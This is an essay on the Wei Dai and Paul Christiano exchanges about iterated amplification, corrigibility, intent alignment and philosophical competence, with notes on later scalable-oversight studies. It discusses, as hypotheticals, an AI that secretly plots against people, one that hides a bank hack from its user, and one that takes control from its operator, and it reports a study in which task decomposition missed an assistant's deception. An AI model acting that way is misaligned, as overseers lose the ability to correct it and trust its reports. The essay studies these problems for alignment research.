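# Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on corrigibility, amplification and philosophical competence

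## What does Christiano propose, and why does Wei Dai think philosophy is the difficulty?

Since 2016 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai have argued, mostly in blog posts and comment threads on the forum LessWrong, about what it would take for advanced AI to turn out well. Christiano proposed a method of training AI systems and hoped it would produce assistants that stay helpful and under human control, so that people could work out the hard questions about values later. Dai doubts that people will get those questions right just because their assistants are obedient, or that the assistants will help much.

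Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he later ran the language model alignment team. By 2021, when the podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed him, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. Dai is a computer engineer who proposed b-money, an early design for electronic cash, in 1998. He later developed updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice in which an agent picks a whole policy instead of one act at a time.

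### Iterated amplification

Training a model on a task requires a way to tell good performance from bad. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can grade an economic policy just by looking at it. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model strongly optimized for that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method that builds the training signal from smaller judgments that a person can make. Many later writers call it IDA, short for iterated distillation and amplification.

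Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Snap human judgments would be poor, and the real results would take ten years to arrive. So the overseer, the human whose judgment the whole system builds on, asks several copies of the current AI smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Suppose the copies answer that the first design serves more people but needs a risky tunnel, and that the second is a third cheaper. The overseer weighs these answers and recommends the first design, provided the city can accept a delay. The developers then train the model to produce that final answer from the original question without the intermediate steps. The result is a faster model that is slightly better than its predecessor, and the overseer uses copies of it in the next round. Those copies can also give a better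 answer to "which costs less?", because the model has learned from rounds in which an overseer split that question into construction costs, maintenance and disruption.

In the paper's notation the human is H, the model is X, and the two working together are Amplify^H(X). Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the system records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer.
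2. A second model, H′, learns from those records to imitate the human's part, which spares the human most of the work.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start, X answers at random and H has to ignore it. X then learns to give the answers H can give unaided. With X's help, H does a little better, and X learns from those better answers, which keep improving as X does. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of H that do just 10% better than one.

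Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. One was to apply a permutation of 64 items many times. Applying it 2k times can be split into applying it k times, then applying it k more times to the result. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Each task took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure, whereas ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human. The experiments show that the loop can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

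The method resembles AlphaZero, the game-playing system in which a search procedure improves on a neural network's moves and the network then learns to imitate the search. The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, but iterated amplification has no such external score. The standard for a good answer about transit is implicit in how the overseer combines the sub-answers, which requires judgments of value as well as fact, such as which risks are acceptable and how much a benefit in thirty years is worth now. Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns these judgments along with everything else. Much of Dai's worry comes from the fact that nothing outside the overseer's judgment would reveal that the judgment was bad.

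The general idea has lasted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the main techniques for keeping very capable systems under control, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes "amplified oversight" part of Google DeepMind's first line of defence. But stacking weaker overseers beneath stronger systems has limits. This nested oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time in the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points (a chess-style rating of strength) above the baseline overseer.

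### Why the overseer sees only small pieces

A team built from copies of one person shares that person's weaknesses. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says that a copy might on rare occasions misbehave by chance, in which case a larger group can outvote it. But some inputs, which he calls attacks, might make the person misbehave every time. If a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the project, it would persuade every copy of him, so adding more copies wouldn't help.

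His remedy is security amplification, which shows the overseer only small pieces of a task so that no single input is rich enough to mislead or manipulate. The splitting is done by meta-execution, in which agents break a question into small sub-questions and pass them to one another as structured messages, so no individual ever considers anything as complex as the original. Let k₀ be the complexity of questions too simple to split further, and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is larger than k₀, the group can break any dangerous input into pieces that are safe because each is below k_A. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on an individual. If a group is built out of such groups, the complexity of the simplest attack should grow until nobody could feasibly construct one.

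This needs a measure of complexity under which sub-questions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano suggests k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would come up with Q. Half the time, this person picks a larger question and then takes one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. "When did this happen?" comes up when asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression and when asking whether it followed from the Spanish flu. It gets probability from both questions, so it counts as simpler than either. If a question has 16 sub-questions, each must leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure this definition was not right and expected someone to find a better one.

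Whether k_A exceeds k₀ is an empirical question, and Christiano proposed a feasible way to test it but gave no result. One person writing a query every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, and a dedicated team could plausibly check 100 million random queries for attacks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attacks, quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and unsure in between. The restriction also means that a person who never sees the whole task can't use everything they know about it, a drawback that Christiano acknowledged and Dai pressed him on.

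### Corrigibility in place of a finished theory of values

The splitting is supposed to protect the overseer's helpfulness. Christiano calls this corrigibility, a word other writers often use more narrowly, such as for an AI that lets people switch it off. In his June 2017 post *Corrigibility*, he says he wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources while keeping control of them. They should also help make sure that later AI systems keep doing all this.

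The alternative is to give an AI a theory of human values and let it pursue them. It might still accept correction, but only while correction served those values. Christiano thinks this is fragile because if the AI's version of the values differs even slightly from what people would endorse on reflection, the AI and its overseer become adversaries, and the AI has a reason to resist the correction that would fix the error. The assistant he prefers acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. It switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. An AI can predict such preferences without a deep model of human values. For example, it can learn that people object to being deceived long before it learns what they would think about population ethics.

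Christiano also argues that an AI with a slightly wrong picture of the overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would like that picture improved. Small errors should therefore shrink as corrigible systems design their successors, whereas errors in a fixed set of values would persist or grow. He describes a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, so developers have to get close enough but needn't build an agent that exactly shares humanity's values or philosophical views. For the same reason, he expects amplification to survive some drift in values from round to round, provided the drift never gets large enough to break corrigibility.

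Christiano called the post rambling and not at all formal, and he granted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of the learning process. *Universality and security amplification* describes a subtler hazard. A group might ask "What does the user want?", obtain a description of the user's values, and then ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Each step looks innocent, but together they bring back an optimizer with a fixed theory of values, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Christiano concluded that the overseer would need not just good sense but an understanding of which kinds of optimization cause this problem. He expected theoretical progress on this but did not claim to have made it.

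### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Even if an assistant stays corrigible, its user still has to decide what to use it for. Dai's "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty", posted in February 2019, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. Obvious candidates are what has value and whose experiences matter morally. A civilization could avoid every accident with its AI systems and still put its resources to worthless or terrible use because it answered these questions wrongly.

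Dai expects AI to make the problem worse. He has argued that machines help first with the activities people understand best in computational terms, such as calculation, proof and chess. Moral philosophy is likely to come near the end, because people can't say what they are doing when they try to figure out their values and might not recognize a correct answer. Technology would then keep giving people larger choices without a matching gain in philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method of solution.

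When he first made the argument, he saw three possible solutions. The first was for people to solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers. People would then have to agree, by a deadline, on questions philosophers have disputed for centuries, and an error built in at that stage might be permanent.

They could instead solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and then build an AI that does philosophy on its own. Because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, Dai infers that if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't be much help in solving it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who debated the post with him, didn't see why, since an overseer with a capable, corrigible AI should find metaphilosophy easier than an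 overseer without one. Shah's point is strong if the AI is at least somewhat good at philosophy, but it's uncertain whether it would be.

The AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from people, or run simulations of people and let them do the thinking. Dai's concern about learning is the lack of ground truth. Developers can push machine learning hard in science because experiments eventually expose mistakes, but philosophy has no equivalent check. Shah expected AI systems to end up with roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, including philosophy, because their training would resemble the way humans developed. Dai agreed that this could happen, since humans acquired philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands and machines might too, but he thought it was risky to count on. He asked how anyone without a solution to metaphilosophy would know whether such an AI was helping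 them or leading them astray. Simulated people would have human faults as well as human abilities, although Dai saw some promise in having an AI consult idealized humans, because a sufficiently powerful AI might then undo damage already done to real people's values.

Other people suggested two further routes, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. In one, called a long reflection, humanity agrees to halt technological progress at some point after advanced AI arrives but before settling space, and works on the philosophical problems for as long as it takes, perhaps thousands or millions of years. Everyone able to continue technological progress would have to refrain for all that time, and a single large defector could make the plan fail.

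The other comes closest to Christiano's plan. Developers make AIs corrigible to their users. Some of those users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe, with a fair share of the universe's resources, until somebody solves the philosophical problems. This works only if enough users care. Dai suspects that most people either don't know what their values are or are confidently mistaken about them, and an assistant that defers to its user has no independent standard for detecting such mistakes. He also worries about value corruption, in which manipulation or unfamiliar circumstances change a person's values in ways the person would reject on good reflection. He argues that any corruption that happens while the AI is just following its user will probably never be reversed, because the corrupted user is the one giving the instructions.

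None of this proves that the corrigible route fails. The routes can also support one another. Corrigible assistants might protect the people who carry out a long reflection, or work on metaphilosophy alongside them. Dai has said that he isn't against research on corrigibility, and he once told Christiano that he knew of no other approach that would be a better use of Christiano's time. But he objected to confidence in corrigibility strong enough to discourage people from examining the alternatives.

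### The exchanges in order

- **March 2016.** In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Dai names Christiano's approach as the only somewhat developed alternative he knows to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and calls himself "pretty skeptical". He goes on to question how an AI with no philosophical ability of its own could give an overseer useful answers about philosophy.
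- **June 2017.** Christiano publishes *Corrigibility* on his own blog. LessWrong's *Iterated amplification* index dates the repost there to 27 November 2018.
- **Spring 2018.** In *Prize for probable problems* Christiano offers $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach is doomed, with entries due by 20 April. That same April, Dai replies to the essay on security amplification and asks whether an AI can learn corrigibility safely at all if the overseer only ever sees small pieces.
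- **November 2018.** Christiano proposes to reserve the word "alignment" for an AI's trying to do what its operator wants. Dai and others dispute so narrow a use.
- **February 2019.** Dai posts "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty".
- **May 2021.** Christiano proposes shielding deliberation, the process by which people work out what they want and what is true, from the pressures of competition, and Dai questions whether that would be enough. In his interview with Filan later that year, Christiano says that among the dangers of AI other than misalignment, the kind that scares him most is humanity's deliberation going down a bad path.

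## Can amplification preserve what a person knows about helping and about philosophy?

Security amplification keeps the overseer safe by never showing them a whole task. Dai's main objection to it begins with the example of translation, which Christiano had raised himself. Good translators mostly can't explain how they translate, and much of their skill would go unused if they answered questions about a word or two at a time instead of reading whole sentences in context. Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks and accept this loss, which leaves what he called an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. He hoped the amplified system could later recover missing skills from outside sources, such as human experts.

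In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post from April 2018, Dai argued that the loss goes well beyond translation. An assistant has to work out what a request means and keep the person who made it in control, and people do both without knowing how. Dai tried to describe what he does when he is being helpful. Roughly, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, leaves the user in charge. He couldn't write down the background knowledge, the procedure or the judgment involved. He expected an overseer who saw only fragments to read requests too literally and misunderstand them without noticing, because an ambiguous sentence often looks clear to someone with a shallow grasp of the language.

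Learning from outside experts doesn't obviously help. If the system sends them large queries, it may corrupt them and then learn their corrupted ideas of what helping means. If it sends them small ones, their tacit knowledge is lost again. Dai therefore saw no way to learn corrigibility safely. William Saunders, who joined the thread, described the same problem as a trade-off. Overseers who see a lot might be competent but open to manipulation into working against the user, while those who see very little might be safe but too incompetent to keep the user in control. He didn't know whether any level in between would be both safe and competent enough.

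The difficulty arose partly because the scheme had changed. In March 2016 Dai had described the overseer as something like an uploaded human with a day to think, who would keep nearly everything they knew, and Christiano hadn't objected. Security amplification came that October, but Dai realised only during the 2018 thread how alien the low-level agents would have to be, with no common sense and no real grasp of language. He wished Christiano had written a post telling readers in big letters to throw out their old intuitions.

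### The undisciplined children

Dai asked to see a real decomposition and supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and says they "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Read literally, it describes only some of the undisciplined children, but it can also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be like this.

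Christiano's procedure tries every way of cutting the list of words in two. For each cut, one agent lists the plausible meanings of the first part and another lists those of the second. Other agents then ask what each pair of meanings would mean together and how plausible that is. If the cut falls before "couldn't", the first agent reports a noun phrase that refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}. The second reports a verb phrase whose use implies {z} and which attributes {w} to its subject. Together, these mean that the speaker is implying {x} and {z} and asserting that {y} has the property {w}. Each bracketed letter is a pointer to another message, so the agent who combines the halves needn't know that {y} is a group of children. To judge plausibility, other agents ask what would follow if the sentence were true, how else the speaker could have put it, and how likely anyone is to want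 to say such a thing.

This gets to the literal meaning. Christiano thought the second reading would take much more work, and he wasn't sure the system could find it without searching a very large database for the idiom or checking nearby meanings that speakers might confuse with the literal one. He also said working out the whole tree would be exponentially slow, which is tolerable in his scheme because the trained model only has to imitate the result. The example gives some support to both Dai and Christiano. A person can do useful work on tiny inputs, but the work required increases steeply where a fluent reader would rely on tacit knowledge.

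Dai next objected that the person in this process has become a "human transistor". He argued that if overseers can't use their native ability to model people and spot ambiguities, they must be following an explicit procedure, which a programmer could write down and run on a computer. Christiano still saw two advantages to his method. People working on small inputs can do much more than hand-written code, and he suggested letting them read grammatical phrases of up to ten words, which leaves room for ordinary understanding. More importantly, amplification could take an algorithm that works but is far too slow and make it competitive.

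Dai pointed out that this second case doesn't require a human overseer. Christiano agreed, and estimated that if the scheme works, there is about a 50% chance that a hand-written algorithm would end up replacing the human. This is a large concession, because in about half of the successful cases the scheme would depend on someone having written down a good enough substitute for a person's tacit knowledge of how to help.

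### Skills on the way to other skills

In 2018 machine learning could produce a decent translator from pairs of sentences, but it couldn't learn to analyse sentences the way a linguist does, which Christiano's decomposition of translation requires. Dai argued more generally that to reach one ability by amplification, a system may first have to acquire another that is harder to learn. A developer who didn't care about safety could skip that step and reach the intended ability sooner. Language models can now both translate and analyse sentences, so translation is no longer a good example, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

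Christiano agreed that the method is restricted to tasks where learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task itself. Dai then proposed a task that seemed to violate this restriction, predicting some property of a molecule. A neural network might learn this directly from measurements. But if the overseer splits the problem up, one of the subtasks is to simulate quantum mechanics, and if the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, another is to discover it.

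Christiano replied that amplification should find whatever structure lets the ordinary network make its prediction, and that this structure needn't be physics. Sometimes it will be a rule that works for no visible reason, and then someone has to argue separately that relying on it is safe. He also said that amplification probably has to be able to reproduce or check most of what the network does implicitly, because otherwise the overseer can't supervise it properly. He didn't claim to know how to meet this demanding condition.

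A related question was how the system would recover from the overseer's mistakes. When customers send back bad translations, gradient descent can correct a neural network by working out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusting it. In amplification, the human's behaviour is fixed and the answer comes from an enormous tree of small judgments. Dai asked what would happen if the overseer lacked a concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it). A human programmer debugging translation software looks at an intermediate result and sees that it makes no sense, but doing so requires the intuition that splitting up the task removed.

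Saunders tried to build a substitute in which an overseer would start from the corrected final answer, ask how each sub-answer should have been different, and then repeat the question for the sub-answers beneath it. In his example, the system breaks a vase because its database doesn't include the fact that vases break. It traces the failure to that gap, adds the fact and is more careful next time. He argued that one such pass needn't take more work than producing the answer did. Dai doubted that agents with so little context could tell which part had caused the failure.

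Christiano didn't expect to use this kind of repair. He would add the bad experience to a store of data and trust the process that makes decisions from it, aiming to make fewer errors than an ordinary trained agent in the first place. Dai asked where that process would come from. Ordinary training finds one by searching for whatever works, and Christiano had called a similar search over decompositions "scary business" because it brings back the normal problems with machine learning. Christiano answered that some trial and error is unavoidable. If someone hands you a black box containing a random circuit of 20 gates, you have to guess and check at some point, and you can only be careful about it. This seems to me the least completely answered of Dai's technical objections, since the scheme was meant to avoid trusting a process just because it performs well.

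### How much the overseer has to know at the start

Christiano's broader reply was that Dai was asking too much of the small overseer. He agreed that it couldn't reliably detect ambiguity. He hoped to find a core of simple reasoning that never starts optimizing against the user as it is amplified, and that gets better at everything else, including modelling the user. After a few rounds of amplification it would still be poor at these things, and it would probably have to gather information from the world. Saunders added that there is no limit on preparation, so researchers could spend years training the overseers, write them a manual of ways that small questions go wrong, and test them with difficult queries before they start.

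The overseers would also need to ask the right questions. Christiano had already warned against asking which behaviour is best according to a description of the user's values. In the thread he suggested that an agent treat the description as only its best guess and ask what it should do in light of that guess, which leaves room to find out more before acting. An agent looking for the fastest way to make the user some toast should also ask about a method's drawbacks while working the method out. If its reasoning arrives at a step like making sure that a meddlesome human can't interfere, it should notice that the step is bad. Dai wondered whether this was just value learning. Christiano said amplification was the most plausible way he knew to do value learning, provided the agents kept harmful steps out of the reasoning as well as the final goal. But he admitted he didn't know exactly what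 an overseer should do to stay corrigible.

Alex Zhu, another participant, thought that amplification would distort too much of what a person knows. He gave examples of people struggling to pass on their knowledge, such as a founder trying to explain to a professional manager what kind of person should run the company. Christiano thought these were good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI needs to share it to be safe.

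By this point Dai had concluded that he "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and he said so in a note at the top of his post. He had thought it required being good at helping, whereas Christiano meant helping to the best of one's ability, however limited. Dai also pointed out that Christiano's essay encouraged this reading, and Christiano agreed. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to his public writing, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess at the time about how amplification could work. That same month, he replied to Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

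The correction narrows Dai's argument but does not refute it. If corrigibility needs little skill, a small overseer may well have it. Dai then asked how much such an overseer could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and protect their share of the future against AIs built with fewer scruples. The thread does not settle these questions.

### When the missing skill is philosophical

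Losing tacit knowledge could do more harm in philosophy than in translation, and the loss could take longer to notice, because philosophy has no equivalent of a customer who can complain.

Christiano sketched how the system might represent someone's values. A message would read roughly: in situations of type {x} the user mostly cares about {y}, but that might change if you could influence {z}. Here {z} might include the amount of morally relevant experience in the world, and that phrase would refer to another large tree containing the facts the user would consider and the conditions under which they would change their mind. Dai noted that expected utility theory, the standard formal account of value, doesn't cover most of this. He asked whether someone needed to develop a better theory first, or whether the system would just improvise. Christiano expected it to improvise, saying that people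 also have informal ideas about their values and make them more precise over time.

Dai thought this carried two risks. In the short run, the improvised method might be much worse than the one people are born with. People start with expectations about human values, some inherited and some learned, and revise them through a process in the brain that nobody understands. In the long run, the system would have to improve its own method, and it might be worse at that than people are, because whatever lets people get better at philosophy may be equally hard to put into words. He regarded these risks as independent, since a system could handle everyday questions about its user's wishes very well and still go wrong once it started revising how it answers them.

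Christiano responded that amplification doesn't have to solve the long-run problem, because the system "is free to admit ignorance or delegate to a different process". He was aiming for an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act sensibly given its limits. He conceded that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress if people couldn't automate it. He also questioned whether philosophy was special, since machines might equally fail to learn to negotiate treaties, write laws or anticipate problems five years ahead. If each of these counts as a separate risk, he argued, there are thousands of such risks.

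Dai replied to the first point that knowing when to admit ignorance, or whom to delegate to, already takes philosophical competence. If the AI lacks it, the user must have it and step in. An overseer who made up a way of learning values without any theory behind it may have no idea where it stops working. On the second point, he argued that an AI could replace most of the abilities on Christiano's list with something else, such as planning from consequences, learning from historical data or applying a good understanding of philosophical reasoning. Planning from consequences needs a sound idea of what to aim for, and the philosophical route needs metaphilosophy, so a failure in either of those two would spread to much of the rest. He warned that these thoughts were new and might be confused.

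Christiano wasn't persuaded. People use many rules of thumb in politics and law, and an AI without them might do worse or take longer even if it could eventually rediscover them all. He granted that recognizing one's own errors can be hard, but saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic failing like overconfidence. He thought a system that behaves reasonably in the short run must already be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence later. Dai replied that the system might fail in other ways, by making changes that gradually worsen its method or by improving it too slowly to keep up with everything else.

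I think Dai has the stronger argument about slowness. An AI that knows its limits can decline to answer, but that doesn't speed up philosophy, and Christiano had already acknowledged that moral progress might fall behind. Dai's claim that so many other abilities depend on philosophy is less well supported, since people have long negotiated treaties without agreeing on what is valuable.

### What became of the scheme

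Christiano said in 2018 that there was a significant risk he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his approach. In March 2024 Dai said that the AI laboratories were not deploying it. Models now get their grasp of language and people mainly from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of human text. This is close to the alternative Dai raised in his post when he asked what amplification would add over learning these things directly. Pretraining largely removes the literal-minded overseer, but it also gives up the protection that small inputs were supposed to provide.

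Researchers still discuss the idea. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a template in which the stronger AI is aligned because everything it does originates in human supervision. Dai asked how much of a person's knowledge remains in that supervision once tasks are split up. The wider field, usually called scalable oversight, is active, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explores using language models to advance it.

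There is also now some evidence about how splitting up a task affects it. In the 2018 thread, Liam Donovan proposed testing whether agents with no context could catch every deceptive action recommended by a malicious expert, but nobody had plans to run the test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. An AI divided up conversations to help people judge whether an assistant was being deceptive, and every deception item came out wrong. The subtasks were about the topic of the conversation, and none was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This looks a lot like Dai's worry, although it may be fairly easy to fix, since the AI could be prompted to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour.

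A larger experiment is harder to interpret. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 safety-related items. In one condition, a model split the task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to a person. Accuracy for groups of three raters rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5%. But on the items the AI got wrong by itself, where an overseer is most needed, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Lost context may not be the main reason for the drop. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers and may have deferred to them. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause.

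Information can also get lost between AI systems. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one model told another to fetch GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The second couldn't open the page, and the study found that failures like this may never reach the model that gave the instruction. None of these experiments tests Christiano's full scheme, with its repeated rounds of training and carefully prepared overseers. But they suggest that when work is divided, the purpose of the task and any problems along the way have to be passed on, and that this doesn't happen by default.

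It is still unknown how far hard research questions can be split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks will need judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much one experiment says about whether a new model is scheming. Splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether this is true of alignment research. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that don't break up easily, in which experts in different fields rule out wrong answers.

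Dai was still raising these concerns in November 2025, when he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had spent years trying to make clear to others. The list includes corrigibility and IDA, with a note about "many scattered comments" on IDA, and has a separate entry on the need for AI to be philosophically competent. When a reader asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made progress on these problems, Dai replied that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems Dai raised about amplification and had attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

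## Is it enough that an AI tries to help, if it reasons badly about values?

If corrigibility only means helping as well as one can, it matters a lot which mistakes an AI can make and still count as corrigible. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai imagined asking an AI to make money for him. The AI hacks into his bank undetected, not knowing that this is against his morals.

Christiano didn't consider the bank hack incorrigible. He would have if the AI had hidden it because it knew Dai would object, or if it had reduced people's usual ways of finding out what it was doing and correcting it. He thought developers could plausibly prevent those things because an AI has to go out of its way to do them, whereas nobody can prevent every mistake. He called the hack a failure of competence that a capable AI would probably avoid. Saunders instead thought the AI had formed a rough model of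 its user's morals and optimized for it too hard without asking questions. He thought an AI could learn not to do that without knowing much about the user.

In Christiano's own example, which has higher stakes, an AI runs simulations whose inhabitants suffer because it doesn't realise that this raises a moral issue. People on the forum call this mindcrime. Christiano calls it a moral error by an aligned AI, and points out that people could make the same error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, by contrast, is not aligned. It keeps the plan secret because it knows that people don't want to be killed.

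### What "trying to do what I want" means

Christiano said he was reading the phrase *de dicto* rather than *de re*, a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. On the de re reading, the assistant isn't trying to get what the user wants, because the user wants oranges. On the de dicto reading, the assistant is trying to get whatever the user wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned, and the AI that commits mindcrime is aligned in the same sense.

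In a post first published in April 2018 and reposted that November, Christiano clarified that by an aligned AI he meant one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. Learning everything about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. He treated getting an AI to try to do the right thing as one problem and working out which thing is right as another. He later called this narrower property intent alignment. It is weaker than corrigibility. An AI that effectively pursued Christiano's long-term values might temporarily take control away from him to expand faster and keep him safe, and he would call that AI aligned but not corrigible.

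Dai couldn't see where the boundary was between an AI that tries to help but fails and one that isn't trying to help. He described an AI that uses a hand-coded procedure to infer what its user wants. It generally works well but misses the user's objection to mindcrime. By Christiano's standard, this AI seems to be aligned. But value-learning errors vary in kind and severity, and some must be so bad that nobody would say the AI was trying to do what its user wanted. A later reviewer of Christiano's post raised the same problem about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about behaviour are poor enough, it will infer an entirely wrong goal, and it isn't clear whether an AI pursuing that goal is trying to help and failing or just doing something else.

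Dai suggested a formal definition: an AI is X% aligned if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this didn't describe how the AI behaves when someone runs it. With infinite computing power, the AI would no longer have the imperfect models of people that he and Dai were arguing about. He had no formal definition of his own and didn't think anyone else had a convincing one. Every workable definition has to tolerate some errors, because no AI will know every morally relevant fact. That is a fair defence of a vague boundary, and the plotting AI and the mistaken one are still clearly different. But the vagueness matters if real systems fall somewhere in between.

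Dai also complained that the word "alignment" misleads readers. Arbital, a reference site with articles by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. If readers used to this definition heard that many people favour Christiano's approach to "alignment", they would think the approach was meant to solve many more problems than it was. Christiano replied that he had called his topic the "control problem" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI started an email discussion that led him to switch. He also thought Arbital's definition was much too broad. It would include research in fundamental physics that helps an AI avoid causing a physics disaster and, he added later, any work on AI capabilities that makes good outcomes more likely.

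Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Dai had taken "what the operator wants" to mean what the operator currently thinks they want. Christiano meant a hard-to-define idealization, and for him, adding "truly" before "wants" only gave emphasis. So an AI aligned in his sense may be trying to serve values its operator hasn't worked out yet. That aim is more ambitious than Dai had thought, but it also gives a well-meaning AI a difficult philosophical question to answer.

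### Urgent problems on both sides

In a comment on the November repost, Rohin Shah said Christiano's definition splits AI safety into motivation and competence. He liked this because people sometimes do try to help one another, whereas nobody knows how to write down the best behaviour for achieving someone's goals. He also expected incompetence to cause small problems and thought motivation was the major, urgent difficulty.

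Dai agreed that the split could be very useful, but it moved problems he considered crucial into the competence half and implied that they mattered less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano conceded that it's bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly, and said he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent.

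Christiano still ranked these problems below misalignment, for reasons he called quantitative. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time at more than one in three, and thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those cases. That gives an expected loss of about 7% over 20 years, or 0.3% a year. Trying to influence how society's values change seemed to him maybe ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the danger of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the danger of badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period.

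This is a large disagreement, but it had little effect on what either recommended at the time. Dai guessed that about 20 people were working full-time on motivation and nobody was working on value corruption. He argued that value corruption should have two people even if it were a tenth the size of the motivation problem. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

Christiano worried so much about motivation because he saw a good chance that an AI built with the understanding people had in 2018 wouldn't be trying to do what they wanted. If it was competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future. He also saw a significant risk that people would become able to build such an AI before they understood the problem well enough, and would build it anyway. He could sketch a similar argument for value corruption, but it depended on many things all being true. Even so, he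 granted that value corruption would be the higher-impact problem for many people to work on.

### How bad would well-meant errors be?

In the April 2018 thread, Bensinger offered a definition somewhat broader than Christiano's. Alignment, he said, means being able to use advanced AI for at least some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible by the operator's explicit or implicit preferences. If the developers make a moral error, an aligned system shouldn't turn it into a catastrophe. Christiano tested this with seven cases, including these four:

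- An AI is under pressure to strike a deal with a competitor in which both agree to pursue a compromise between their values. It makes a binding agreement that people would eventually recognize as a bad one.
- Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in when on reflection people would think it shouldn't have.
- An AI knows that it doesn't understand consciousness, but competition pushes it to take a chance, and it runs simulations that contain a catastrophic amount of suffering.
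- An AI misses a counterintuitive argument for developing as fast as possible and loses half the value of the universe.

Christiano wouldn't call any of the seven cases an alignment problem, because people would face these choices whether or not they built AI. Alex Zhu had thought of all seven as alignment failures. He expected that by default, an AI trying to do the right thing would make a mistake like one of these.

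Zhu argued that a helpful AI has to know when to check with its user. He called an AI "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, the AI classifies it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. He thought the AI would need the user's own concepts to do this in unfamiliar situations, and that an AI whose mind started out very different from a person's might not be able to learn them. Such an AI could make a rare but enormous error even if it was corrigible.

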